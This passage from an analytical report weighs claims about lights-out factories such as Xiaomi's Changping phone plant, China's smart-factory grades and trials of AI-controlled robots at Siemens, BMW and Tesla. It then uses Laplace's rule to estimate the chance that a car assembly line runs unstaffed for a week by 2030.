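Xiaomi's line therefore needs about a quarter as much labour per phone. If the 220 people work in several shifts, the hours per phone are lower, but the ratio holds if Xiaomi counted both lines the same way. Xiaomi also chose the conventional line for the comparison, and it had as much reason as Mazak did in 1981 to choose one that made its own line look good.

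Even so, a large saving in phone assembly would be new. Foxconn fell far short of its 2011 robot target partly because phones are delicate and change every year. Xiaomi designs its own phones and most of its own machines, and it says it can now convert a line to a new model in ten hours instead of a week. A line that makes 600 phones an hour around the clock would lose 6,000 phones of output during a ten-hour conversion, compared with about 100,000 during a week-long one.

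*Xiaomi показала завод будущего, который учится и становится умнее* (Jin, 2026) reports further claims that Lei made in September 2026. When a machine fits the back cover to a phone, the gap on either side must be no more than 0.05 millimetres. Engineers used to spend about four hours adjusting the settings for this, and Xiaomi's software now proposes them in two minutes. Finding and fixing a fault on the line used to take two hours and now takes three minutes.

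Shorter repairs raise output, but they don't make a line more autonomous if a technician still has to do them. Singh notes that many factories have software that only displays sensor readings, so a person has to act on them. Xiaomi's software apparently acts on some readings. According to Huy Duc, it automatically changes the pressure of a glue pump when the weather makes the glue thicker or thinner. But Xiaomi does not seem to have published how often a person has to intervene.

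No outsider appears to have audited these figures. Schmidt and Chiang both visited at Xiaomi's invitation. Schmidt could not take photographs and had to use the company's own, and Chiang came with a group of journalists before a phone launch. Such visits are good evidence that the machines work and that people still work beside them, but visitors can't confirm an automation rate or yearly output from a tour.

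### One phone per second

In October 2026 the Indian businessman Harsh Goenka wrote on X that Xiaomi's plant made a phone every second with no workers on the shop floor. *‘So much to learn from China!’* (2026) repeated the claim alongside Xiaomi's stated capacity of 10 million phones a year. One phone per second, sustained for a year, would be about 31.5 million phones, more than three times that capacity.

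| Stated figure | Average time per phone | Phones in a year without a break |
|---|---|---|
| One phone per second | 1 second | 31.5 million |
| Up to 30,000 phones a day | 2.9 seconds | 11 million |
| 10 million phones a year | 3.2 seconds | 10 million |
| One phone every six seconds | 6 seconds | 5.3 million |

Xiaomi's financial figures provide another check on the claim of one phone per second. Xiaomi expected the plant's yearly output to be worth 50 to 60 billion yuan, or 5,000 to 6,000 yuan per phone if it makes 10 million. At the same value per phone, output of one phone per second would be worth roughly 160 to 190 billion yuan a year. Xiaomi's revenue from all its phones in 2025 was 186 billion yuan, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

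The claim probably began with the earlier plant at Yizhuang. Lei told a conference in 2019 that it would produce 60 phones a minute (Gizchina, *Xiaomi 5G factory will produce 60 smartphones per minute*; CnTechPost, 2020). But Yizhuang's capacity was one million phones a year, and at that speed it would have made them all in less than 12 days. Lei may have meant the speed of a single process. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* calls the figure "a bit of an exaggeration".

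The six-second figure is probably the speed of one line, since 600 phones an hour is one every six seconds. Two such lines running all year could make 10.5 million phones. Changping has 11 phone lines, which together could make almost 58 million. The plant's stated capacity is only about 17 percent of that. Some lines may be slower or make only parts of a phone, or the lines may be idle for much of the year. Long idle periods would be hard to reconcile with reports that the plant runs around the clock.

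Six lines working at full speed would together finish one phone per second, so the factory could match the viral claim for an hour. It is unlikely to sustain that rate for a year, because doing so would require far more capacity than Xiaomi reports.

Xiaomi shipped 165.2 million phones in 2025, so at full capacity Changping would have made 6 percent of them. The company does not seem to publish the plant's actual output.

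### The Shenyang machine-tool workshops

General Technology Group, a Chinese state company, makes machine tools in Shenyang. By September 2026 it had converted three workshops there into dark factories. In *探访“黑灯工厂”*, 武 and 洪 (2026), two reporters from the state news agency Xinhua, describe visiting one at ten in the evening and seeing hardly anyone. Driverless carts brought parts to more than ten large machining centres, and robot arms picked up the parts and clamped them in place.

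Automatic clamping is an advance on the practice in 1981, when workers usually clamped the parts by hand before an unstaffed night shift.

The reporters write that the workshop can run for 24 hours without stopping, but the company does not seem to have published how many hours it actually runs with nobody there. The workshop's cameras also look for people smoking, so people presumably still enter it.

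Wang Xianchun, who heads a lathe section, said that one person used to look after one or two machines at most and had to load them by hand. He said that production efficiency had since risen by 50 percent, which could mean at least two things:

- If output per worker rose by 50 percent, the same output now takes two-thirds as many people.
- If output per machine rose by 50 percent, the machines may simply be working 24 hours a day instead of 16.

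Either would be a respectable improvement, but neither implies that the workers are gone. If the company had removed nearly all of them, output per worker would have risen many times over. The second meaning fits an added night shift well, but faster loading could also produce a 50 percent gain.

### The Guanbaoshan ore plant

The steelmaker Ansteel owns an ore plant at Guanbaoshan, in Liaoning province, where two large ball mills (rotating drums full of steel balls) grind the ore. 武 and 洪 describe robots that inspect the equipment and clean the floor, while staff run the whole process from a control centre two kilometres away.

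This hall may have fewer workers than the one in Shenyang, but it was easier to run without them because ore flows through it in bulk. Like the wire-rod mill at Donawitz, it is best compared with refineries and chemical plants.

Moving operators two kilometres away protects them from noise and dust but doesn't necessarily reduce their number. Someone must also still replace the mills' balls and drum linings as they wear out. Xinhua doesn't give the number of staff or the tonnage, so it is impossible to tell how much labour Ansteel saved.

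### Plants outside China

Fanuc's motor-parts factory of 2024 and Bosch's Dresden chip factory of 2021 are among the best-documented new plants elsewhere. Neither company promised a factory without workers, and their claims are more modest than Xiaomi's of 2020. They are also easier to test, because Fanuc gives the hours when people are away and Bosch gives the number of employees.

### What China's smart-factory grades certify

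Since 2024, six Chinese government bodies have sorted "smart factories" into four grades. These were the approximate totals in 2026:

| Grade | January | Early September | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | over 35,000 | over 56,000 | – |
| Advanced | over 8,000 | over 9,000 | over 13,000 by the end of September |
| Excellent | over 500 | over 500 | over 500 by the end of September |
| Leading | 15 | 15 | 49 in November |

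The January totals come from *智能工厂发展报告* (2026), by the state research institute 中国信息通信研究院, and the early September totals come from the Xinhua report on Shenyang. *我国拟新增34家领航级智能工厂* (周, 2026) gives the totals for the end of September. The grades overlap because a factory must qualify as basic before it can become advanced, so adding the totals would count some factories more than once.

China's industry ministry published the conditions for each grade of smart factory in 2024, in *智能工厂梯度培育要素条件*. A basic factory must collect its most important data in real time, automate its key production steps and manage production with software. Factories must also reach a minimum level on a national scale of manufacturing maturity: level two for the basic and advanced grades, three for excellent and four for leading.

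These conditions imply that people work in the factories. Every company in the scheme must have a group of specialists in smart manufacturing. The 2025 edition of *智能工厂梯度培育要素条件* also calls for a basic factory to use software to manage human resources, purchasing, sales and stock.

To qualify for the leading grade in 2026, a factory had to use AI in at least 60 percent of the listed applications, be among the best in the world on its main technical and economic measures, and pass its methods on to other companies, according to *北京项目首次入选领航级智能工厂培育名单* (Beijing Daily, 北京日报, 2026). A factory can meet the AI requirement with systems that design production processes or schedule deliveries, without removing anyone from the floor. One of the new leading factories, a television maker, uses AI to write a complete process plan in five minutes.

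Another leading-grade factory is a shipyard that builds gas tankers, according to 毛 (2026) in *智能工厂拓宽制造业版图*. Large shipyards employ thousands of people, so even a factory in this highest grade can have a very large workforce. The 34 factories that joined the grade in November had raised output per employee by an average of 34.4 percent, according to 王 and 罗 (2026) in *我国新增34家领航级智能工厂*. A factory with that gain would still need about three-quarters of its staff to make the same amount as before.

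The number of basic factories grew by about 60 percent in eight months, partly because companies assess themselves for that grade. The ministry's notice for 2025, *关于开展2025年度智能工厂梯度培育行动的通知*, lets provincial authorities and some state-owned groups certify the advanced grade, so these groups can certify their own plants. The number of advanced factories apparently rose by about 4,000 in September. It is more likely that officials certified many existing factories at once, or that the earlier figure was out of date, than that companies transformed thousands of plants in a few weeks.

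Xiaomi's car plant in Beijing also joined the leading grade in 2026. Xiaomi says the plant has more than 700 robots and is 91 percent automated overall, but an overall rate can hide one stage with many workers. The plant has six main stages: pressing, casting, body building, painting, final assembly and battery production. If the rate were a simple average of these stages and five were fully automated, the sixth would be only 46 percent automated. Xiaomi may weight the stages differently, so this example shows only that the overall rate is a poor guide to how automated assembly is.

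### An old target met, or automated halls in staffed sites?

An optimist can argue that companies are finally building the factories that engineers predicted in the 1970s and 1980s. Many of the earlier projects failed at assembly, but Xiaomi's Changping factory now assembles phones with perhaps a quarter of the usual labour. The optimist can also point out that many of the older examples belonged to companies that sold robots or machine tools, whereas Xiaomi sells phones and Ansteel sells steel.

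The trade magazine All About Industries reports that the plastic-moulding and sheet-metal plants at another Xiaomi factory are fully automated. Fanuc needed more than 20 years to improve its own sheet-metal factory, so Xiaomi's automation would be quick progress if it lasts.

A sceptic can reply that all of these are automated halls inside sites with many employees. The two Xiaomi halls run without intervention "under normal conditions", which excludes the jams and breakdowns that people have to fix. The title of the World Economic Forum's *Why the factory of the future needs both people and automation* reflects the same view.

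The four targets for lights-out predictions help to settle part of this disagreement:

| Plant | Untended process | Untended shift | Hall without direct labour | Empty site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi, Changping | probably | no sign of one | no: people load parts and clean lenses | no |
| General Technology Group, Shenyang | probably | nearly, on the evening of the visit | unclear | no |
| Ansteel, Guanbaoshan | probably | possibly, with operators two kilometres away | probably | no |

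The sceptic is right about the sites, and the night shift in Shenyang is not new, since Fanuc and Mazak had one 45 years earlier. The optimist has a better case on phone assembly. Although Changping is the furthest of the three plants from running without workers, it is the most important for judging the old forecasts, because earlier projects most often failed at assembly.

### What an announcement can prove

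An announcement, especially one followed by a visit, can show that a plant exists and roughly what its machines do. One working example refutes the claim that a task can't be automated. If robots at Changping fit back covers to a tolerance of 0.05 millimetres, robots can do that job, even if the company exaggerates other things.

A factory owner's figures are more credible when they weaken the owner's story. Xiaomi has nothing to gain from overstating the number of people on its lines, so its figure of 220 employees per line is strong evidence against the claim that nobody works there. The figure of 450 for a conventional line is more suspect, because a higher number makes Xiaomi look better.

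Announcements are poor evidence of how common dark factories are, because owners publicise successes more than failures. Announcements also usually describe a plant when it is new, before any troubles like those at Hamtramck and Hall 54 have become clear. For Changping, more than two years of operation is therefore better evidence than anything Xiaomi said on opening day. Yearly output, staff numbers for each hall and a record of interventions would be better still.

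### Predictions made since 2020

Few recent predictions have both a date and a testable threshold, and several of those that do are Xiaomi's. In August 2020 Lei said that a second phase of the smart factory would follow in three years, according to China Daily (2020). In May 2022 he said the second factory would begin production in late 2023 (TechNode, *Xiaomi to open new fully automated smart factory in 2023*, 2022). Huy Duc dates the plant's inauguration to February 2024, and mass production began that July.

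| Prediction | Due | Mark | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei, 2020: second phase of the smart factory | August 2023 | Miss | 6 to 11 months |
| Lei, 2022: second factory begins production | Late 2023 | Miss | 2 to 7 months |
| Xiaomi, 2020: the new factory will be completely unmanned | Late 2023, if due at the planned opening | Miss | about 3 years, still open |
| Xiaomi, 2020: the factory can make over 10 million phones a year | No separate date | Unscorable; Xiaomi now states a capacity of about 10 million | – |
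| Xiaomi, 2024: all production lines running | End of 2024 | Unscorable: 11 lines were running by January 2026 | unknown |
| Unnamed forecaster, 2026: a car maker may fully automate assembly | 2030 | Pending | – |

Xiaomi opened the factory less than a year late, a small delay compared with those of the 1980s forecasts, and built roughly the capacity it had promised. It fell much further short on removing the workers. A company can control when it puts up a building and how many machines it buys, but not how hard the last tasks will be to automate.

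The forecast for 2030 appeared in *小米机器人首次完成汽车工厂8小时产线级作业验证* (2026), a November post on the Chinese technology site ITHome (IT之家) that did not name the forecaster. The post says only that a car maker "may" reach 100 percent automated assembly, so the forecast can't strictly be proved wrong. Reaching 100 percent by 2030 would require a huge advance in four years, since only about 30 percent of assembly steps in VW's Hall 54 were automated in 2014. The post also says that humanoid robots will struggle with wiring and car interiors in the near future.

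## Tests and factory trials of AI-controlled robots

Earlier automation left people with the jobs in which parts bend, products vary or something unexpected happens. Since 2025, several companies have tested whether AI-controlled robots can do these jobs. The robots can now fold laundry, build cardboard boxes and pack mixed orders, which programmed robots could hardly do. But they are often slower than people, and no company seems to have published a record of its robots working full shifts at production speed without human intervention.

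### How a robot foundation model learns a job

An engineer sets up a conventional robot by specifying its movements for one job, perhaps with some adjustment for what a camera sees. A robot foundation model is a large neural network trained on many tasks and used to control robots. Most are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and put out movements. The American company Physical Intelligence trained one in roughly these steps, according to Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*:

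1. The developers started with a network of four billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that had already learned from images and text.
2. They added a smaller network that turns this knowledge into joint and gripper movements, 50 times a second.
3. They trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and many kinds of robot.
4. They trained it further on demonstrations of the particular job. This step is called fine-tuning.
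5. The robot practised. People marked each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes took over to correct a mistake. Another network learned to predict how far the robot was from finishing, so the developers could label which movements had gone better than expected and train the model to favour them.

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on the robot that will do the job is still the default. A factory therefore replaces some programming with demonstrations, but someone still has to prepare the robot for each job.

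Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, rank control methods by flexibility, from fixed programs at the bottom to "generalist" robots at the top, which could take on a new job from an instruction or a demonstration, as a human operator does. Kube and his colleagues, two of whom work at Siemens, place foundation models one level below the top. They used an AI system to check 324 models against 149 industrial criteria, and compared its assessments with those of experts. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria. Most were strong in one or two areas, whereas a factory needs safety, speed, reliable perception and affordable installation together.

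### Espresso, laundry and boxes

Physical Intelligence's own tests are among the most encouraging. The robot, a pair of arms with simple grippers, had 200 seconds to make a double espresso on a commercial machine and ten minutes to fold a flat cardboard sheet into a box, label it and stack it in a crate. The boxes were a kind that a factory uses for packaging. After practice, the robot succeeded more than 90 percent of the time at making espresso and at folding T-shirts and shorts, and about 90 percent of the time at both folding and labelling the boxes. It succeeded less often with a more varied set of laundry, which the company tested with button-up shirts.

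Practice roughly halved the failure rate on the espresso and varied laundry tasks and more than doubled the number of successes per hour. The box task took two rounds of practice, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 in which an expert could step in. Output fell after the first round and then rose to twice the original rate.

In most of the failed box trials, the robot ran out of time. The ten-minute limit was generous, since a person could probably fold, label and stack a box in a minute or two.

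Amin and colleagues also report that the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours without interruption. The espresso figure comes from a single long run, not an average, and the run was not necessarily free of mistakes. At one drink every 200 seconds, the robot would have made 234 drinks, and with a 95 percent success rate about 12 of them would have failed.

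### A blind comparison of four models

Developers usually test their own models. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) compared four publicly available models, including an older one from Physical Intelligence, on the same robot arm. The person running the test did not know which model was in control. The arm had to move wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. The test covered about 990 episodes, each with many items to move. For comparison, a person steered the arm by remote control in 396 of them.

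The best model took about seven times as long per item as the person steering the arm. This comparison is lenient because people are usually much faster with their own hands. *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), a set of slides that the test's makers presented in April 2026, puts the best model at 5 percent of human throughput. Taking seven times as long would mean about 14 percent, so the slides may compare the robot with someone working by hand. According to the slides, the robot also needed help about every four minutes.

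The models might have done better with more careful preparation, since Arkhangelskiy fine-tuned each one using its standard recipe. Newer models would probably do better too. But moving objects between bins is one of the simplest jobs in a warehouse, and much easier than fitting a wiring harness into a car.

Arkhangelskiy also reviewed 13 other papers and found that they typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition and never gave a margin of error. Such small tests can be misleading, because a robot that fails 14 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of succeeding 20 times in a row.

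### A packing job at Siemens

The most informative factory test was also one of the least successful. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) tried to automate one packing job at a Siemens plant in Erlangen, Germany. A robot had to pick up a transparent bag from a pile and put it into a box beside the product. The bag contained a manual and a cable, and nothing could stick up or the box would not close.

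To prepare the job, the team fixed the box and bin in place, added lights and fitted the grippers with special fingertips. It recorded about 900 demonstrations in a laboratory and then another 2,535, about ten hours' worth, in the factory. It started with small piles and neatly arranged bags, and required 70 percent success before making the job harder.

In the final trials, the robot had to empty a bin of 30 bags, with one minute for each attempt. Zhu and colleagues write that the success rate did not meet expectations. They don't report the rate, but they give the percentage of failures due to each cause. In the two hardest trials, those percentages are possible only if the robot failed at least 13 times per trial, so it packed at most 17 of the 30 bags (57 percent) properly. A minute should have been long enough, since the factory demonstrations lasted about 14 seconds on average.

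In 65 percent of the failures, some of the bag's contents ended up on top of the product. A person would shake the contents to the bottom of the bag, but the model had no memory of its recent movements and could not learn to shake repeatedly. The team also gave up on curling the bag to fit the space because this was too hard to demonstrate by remote control. In other failures, the robot picked up several bags at once because it could not see where one transparent bag ended and the next began.

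Engineers had the same trouble with flexible parts in the 1980s, but some of it now looks fixable. Many of the failures began with a poor camera view, and the team suggests using the camera on the robot's other arm. Newer models also have some memory. The trial suggests that the job was not easy, but it lasted only about two weeks, so it is weaker evidence that the robot could never learn it.

### Unfamiliar objects and places

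A robot that could handle a new product without fresh training would remove one of the main costs of automation. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Physical Intelligence model that makes some progress towards this. The model can follow instructions in unfamiliar kitchens. It also folded T-shirts with a type of robot for which its training data included no laundry, and matched expert operators' first attempts at steering that robot. With step-by-step spoken coaching, it loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, an unfamiliar appliance.

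The robot company Figure reported that its robots completed 56 percent of trials in 30 homes they had not seen before (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and Figure counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9 percent. This is rapid progress, but a factory could not use a robot that fails almost half the time.

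Factories are easier for robots than homes in one respect, because engineers can control the lighting, fix the camera and present parts the same way each time. They may need to control these conditions, since *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) lists camera angle, table height and the wording of an instruction among the ordinary variations that make such models hard to test. In the four-model comparison, covering a camera lowered one model's score by 22 percentage points.

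### Robots packing orders for customers

Some AI-controlled robots already do paid work. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two companies that use its models. Ultra, which packs online orders, had a robot work a full shift in a customer's warehouse at 96.4 percent autonomy, with remote staff stepping in when it got stuck. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) gives the robot's rate as 165 items per hour. Weave, which folds laundry at a San Francisco laundromat, reached 92 percent autonomy. Adding Weave's data to the model's early training halved interventions.

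An autonomy figure doesn't show how often the robot needed help. If Ultra's figure is a share of time and the shift lasted eight hours, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes. That could be nine interventions of two minutes or 35 of half a minute.

Even so, this could save a lot of labour. If each robot needs a person 3.6 percent of the time, one person could in theory look after about 28 robots. The real number would be lower because several robots would sometimes need help at once. If the helpers worked remotely, the warehouse floor could be empty, which would count as lights-out operation. Fanuc had a similar arrangement in 1981, with one employee watching the plant on video. Ultra's remote staff can also move the robot, but they can't pick up an item that has rolled out of its reach.

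Physical Intelligence and its partners benefit from good results, and they chose which shift to show. But the customers' orders were real, and the companies disclose that people step in.

### Figure's robots at BMW

The best-known factory trial took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Two of Figure's humanoid robots took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them in a fixture, where ordinary robots welded them. People still did this job, although it was in one of the most automated parts of a car plant. Car makers have been able to automate such work with fixed equipment for decades, but a humanoid might use the same racks and floor space as a person.

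Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives these targets and results for the 11-month trial, which ended in 2025:

| Measure | Target | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | – | more than 1,250 hours, in ten-hour shifts |
| Parts loaded | – | more than 90,000 |
| Time per cycle of three parts | 84 seconds | not stated |
| Cycles with all three parts placed correctly | over 99% per shift | not stated |
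| Interventions | none per shift | not stated |

At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours is an average of one cycle every 150 seconds, a little over half the rate set by the 84-second target. The robots may have been slow, or they may have spent much of the time waiting for the line.

The accuracy target was also much easier to meet than the intervention target. A ten-hour shift has about 430 cycles of 84 seconds, so a robot with 99 percent accuracy would misplace parts about four times per shift. To have a 90 percent chance of completing a shift without misplacing a part, it could fail only about once in 4,000 cycles. Otherwise it would have to notice and correct most of its own mistakes to avoid interventions. Figure writes that "every intervention logged" helped it design the next robot, so people evidently did have to intervene. The robots' forearms broke more often than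 any other part, and Figure redesigned the wrist electronics.

Figure's next model began work at Spartanburg in June 2026, according to *BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina* (Boeriu, 2026). It has a different job, sorting parts into the order the line needs. BMW's decision to continue is a good sign, but neither company seems to have published how many times people have had to intervene with the new robot.

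BMW has gone much further with a narrower kind of automation, in which new cars drive themselves around its plants. A car on a known route is far more predictable than a rack of loose parts. By October 2026, the system had moved one million cars, according to BMW Group's *One million vehicles moved without drivers* (2026), and was in use at four sites.

Other humanoid makers are at an early stage too. The American company Agility Robotics had revenue of $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and sold no robots, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Agility has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, but the buyer is a related party, so the order is weaker evidence of demand. Alex Zhou, the founder of another robotics company, estimates that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, but that only a few thousand are working. Most of the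 others were for entertainment. Factories installed more than 600,000 ordinary industrial robots that year.

### Tesla's Optimus

Elon Musk announced Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, in 2021, three years after he blamed excessive automation for the trouble with the Model 3. He has since given a series of dates for it:

| Date of statement | Target | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype | 2022 | Hit: Tesla showed one in September 2022 |
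| April 2022 | Production of the first version | 2023 | Miss by almost three years |
| April 2024 | Useful work in Tesla's factories | End of 2024 | Miss: still no significant use in January 2026 |
| April 2024 | Sales to other companies | End of 2025 | Miss: now expected in 2027 |
| January 2025 | Several thousand robots built | 2025 | Probable miss: Tesla published no total |
| March 2025 | About 50,000 robots built | 2026 | Almost certain miss |
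| October 2026 | First shipments to customers | 2027 | Pending |

In January 2026, Musk said that Tesla's Optimus robot was still in research and development and had done only basic tasks in the company's factories. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that by October, Tesla had started "early production" at Fremont and had installed most of a line that could make one million robots a year. Musk expected reaching that rate to take "a year, maybe longer". The first customers would use the robots for industrial work.

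Musk hedged several of these dates, so it may be fairer to treat them as having a 50% chance of being met than as promises. About half should then have been met, but only the prototype clearly arrived on time. However, the targets are closely related, and one design delay could have caused most of the misses.

A million robots a year would be well above the number of industrial robots that the world's factories installed in 2025. Tesla has built large production lines before, so it may eventually make Optimus in large numbers. But building the robots would not show that they can do a factory job, and Tesla does not seem to have published hours worked, parts handled or interventions for any job that Optimus does.

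### AI that writes programs and finds faults

AI could also help factories without controlling a robot's movements. It can write programs for machine tools, plan production and suggest the cause of a breakdown. The BCG Henderson Institute expects AI to rapidly lower the barriers to fully automated factories in the next few years, but it bases this forecast on the firm's research and experience with clients, not on published measurements.

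Most of the available numbers come from factory owners such as Xiaomi, which claims faster repairs at Changping. Nobody seems to have published an independent comparison of engineering hours or stoppages with and without AI software.

If AI halved the cost of software, a flexible manufacturing system would cost 18 to 24 percent less, assuming software makes up the same share of the cost as it did in the 1980s. That would make many projects worthwhile, but not the hardest ones. The hypothetical $1.5 million job, for example, would pay for itself in about 17 years instead of 21.

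### From a success rate to an untended shift

In April 2026 the robotics company Generalist said that its new model, GEN-1, had reached "production-level success rates", which Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) puts at 99 percent. That would be excellent for a laboratory test. But a robot that makes one attempt per minute makes 480 in an eight-hour shift, and even a small failure rate then matters. If failures are independent and each one needs a person, these are the results:

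| Success rate per attempt | Failures per shift | Average time between failures | Chance of a shift without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48 | 10 minutes | practically zero |
| 99% | about 5 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | about 0.5 | 17 hours | 62% |
| 99.98% | about 0.1 | 83 hours | 91% |

The table understates how well a robot performs if it can pick up a dropped part and try again. It overstates performance in other ways, because people in a test often reset the scene, refill the bins and stop before anything wears out. In a factory, a person or machine has to do the resetting and refilling during the shift, and also deal with wear.

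Measurements of time between failures also have to account for speed, because a robot that makes one attempt every two minutes instead of every minute will go twice as long between failures without becoming more reliable. When Arkhangelskiy gave the models a longer time limit, the average time between assists rose but the number of items per hour fell.

The most useful figure would therefore be the average number of hours between interventions at production speed. It should count remote help as well as visits to the floor, and cover every shift in the period, not just the best one. To have a 90 percent chance of completing an eight-hour shift without intervention, a robot needs to average about 76 hours between interventions. The best model in the four-model comparison averaged about four minutes, which would have to double about ten times to reach 76 hours. Ultra's packing robot is probably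 closer, but still far short if people stepped in at least nine times during its published shift.

A robot would have to work about 28 consecutive eight-hour shifts without an intervention to show with 95 percent confidence that it averages at least 76 hours between interventions. That is a modest test for a robot that already works every day. Figure's robots ran for the equivalent of about 156 eight-hour shifts at BMW, and the company logged the interventions, so it could already calculate the average.

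## What the record implies for forecasts of AI-driven automation

The published trials of AI-controlled robots are too short and too selective to show whether AI will succeed where earlier automation failed. Forecasters also have to account for more than 40 years of predictions that missed their dates. Both kinds of evidence can be combined to forecast, for example, whether a car final-assembly line will run for a full production week with nobody on the floor by the end of 2030.

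The research firm Gartner (2025) has similarly forecast that at least one car maker will fully automate vehicle assembly by 2030. CarExpert's *Car factory with only robots building cars could open by 2030* reports that analysts at Warburg Research also think this is possible. But Gartner expects new jobs in robot maintenance, so its forecast could come true even if technicians are on the factory floor all day.

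Gartner also predicts that only 5 percent of car makers will still have strong growth in AI investment by 2029, down from over 95 percent, because the current "euphoria" will end in disappointment. Both forecasts could come true, since only one company has to succeed. But if the 5 percent applies to the 25 top car makers that Gartner follows, only about one of them would still be investing heavily enough to try.

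The question about the production week is stricter. If a week means five days of two eight-hour shifts, the line must build cars for sale at its normal speed for all 80 hours without anyone entering the hall, though staff may help the machines remotely.

### Counting similar cases

A forecaster starts with a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to suggest how it will turn out. In eight well-known projects, companies tried to automate far more of their assembly work than was usual at the time:

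- General Motors: the Hamtramck plant, the Saginaw axle plant and the GM10 cars
- Volkswagen: Hall 54
- Fiat: the Cassino plant
- Toyota: the Tahara plant
- Foxconn: phone assembly
- Tesla: the Model 3 line

None of these eight companies seems to have run its assembly for a week with nobody on the floor.

Zero hits in eight cases doesn't mean that the event is impossible. Pierre-Simon Laplace, a French mathematician of the 18th and early 19th centuries, proposed a rule that still gives a sensible answer:

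chance that the next case is a hit = (hits + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

With 0 hits in 8 cases, the rule gives a 1 in 10 chance of a hit in the next case. It assumes that, before any cases come in, every success rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to the count.

That assumption is generous for difficult projects, because the rule gives a 50 percent chance of success when there are no cases. A common alternative adds half a hit and half a miss, which gives about 6 percent for 0 hits in 8 cases.

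The choice of cases also affects the answer:

| Reference class | Hits | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Car final assembly only, without Saginaw and Foxconn | 0 of 6 | 12.5% |
| The eight projects above | 0 of 8 | 10% |
| The eight, plus Adidas's shoes, Philips's shavers and Xiaomi's phones | 0 of 11 | 8% |
| Those eleven, plus Fanuc's robot assembly, if robots there really worked unsupervised for 30 days | 1 of 12 | 14% |

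Overnight machining has had many successes, but it is a poor reference class for this question. Although companies describe both machining and car assembly plants as dark factories, machining is much easier to run unattended.

### One attempt or several?

Laplace's rule gives the chance for the next attempt, but the question is whether any car maker will succeed by 2030. If there were no hits in n cases, the same assumptions give this chance of at least one hit in the next m cases:

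1 − (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

With eight past misses, one serious attempt by 2030 implies a 10 percent chance of success, and three attempts imply 25 percent. Gartner counts 12 leading car makers that are testing advanced robotics, but trying a robot on one job is not a serious attempt to run assembly without people. Counting all 12 as attempts would raise the chance to 57 percent. Even one serious attempt may be a generous assumption, because no car maker seems to have announced a date for running assembly for a week without people.

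The same formula works with years instead of projects. Hall 54 opened in 1983, so about 43 years have passed without a hit, and four years remain. The chance of a hit in those four is 1 − 44/48, or about 8 percent, which is close to the earlier figure of 10 percent.

But the agreement depends on the starting year. Counting from 2016, when Elon Musk told investors that Tesla's production would eventually need essentially no direct labour, gives 27 percent but leaves out most of the attempts. Counting from 1913, when Ford introduced its moving assembly line, gives 3 percent, but that period includes decades when nobody was trying.

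### Correcting the count

The press's preference for spectacular failures matters less here than it would in judging whether companies usually benefit from automating assembly, because a car maker would publicize a line that ran for a week without people. If one such success did go unreported, including it would make the count 1 of 9 and the chance 18 percent.

Unreported failures are more likely, because some companies have probably removed unsuccessful equipment without telling anyone. Four more misses would lower the chance to 7 percent.

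The eight cases are also not independent. Three come from General Motors in the 1980s, under one chairman, and both GM and VW were trying to catch up with Japan. One wrong idea about what robots could do may explain several of the failures. If the eight cases count as only four independent ones, the record becomes 0 successes in 4 and the chance of success rises to 17 percent.

Laplace's rule also can't account for differences in what the companies were attempting. None of the eight was trying to run its assembly hall for a week with nobody in it. Most wanted something easier, such as Volkswagen's 25 percent automation, and still had serious trouble, which is a reason to go below 10 percent. Since some corrections lower the estimate and others raise it, 10 percent is still a reasonable place to start.

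### Updating on new evidence

A forecast is easiest to update with new evidence when it is expressed as odds. A 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9. The forecaster then estimates how much more likely the evidence would be if the event were going to happen than if it were not, and multiplies the odds by that ratio.

For example, AI-controlled robots can now fold boxes and shirts successfully around 90 percent of the time. Suppose there was a 60 percent chance of seeing such results by now if a car line will run unstaffed by 2030, and a 20 percent chance if it won't. The results are then three times as likely if such a line is coming, which raises the odds of one from 1:9 to 3:9, or from a 10 percent chance to a 25 percent chance.

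These inputs are illustrative, since nobody can measure either percentage, and there is a good argument that a ratio of three is too high. Benjie Holson, a colleague of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, points out in a passage Brooks quotes that folding laundry needs little force and tolerates errors of one to three centimetres. Fitting a car's wiring tolerates much less error. Robots might therefore have learned to fold shirts by now whether or not they will be assembling cars by 2030. If the two percentages were 60 and 50, the estimate would rise only from 10 to 12 percent.

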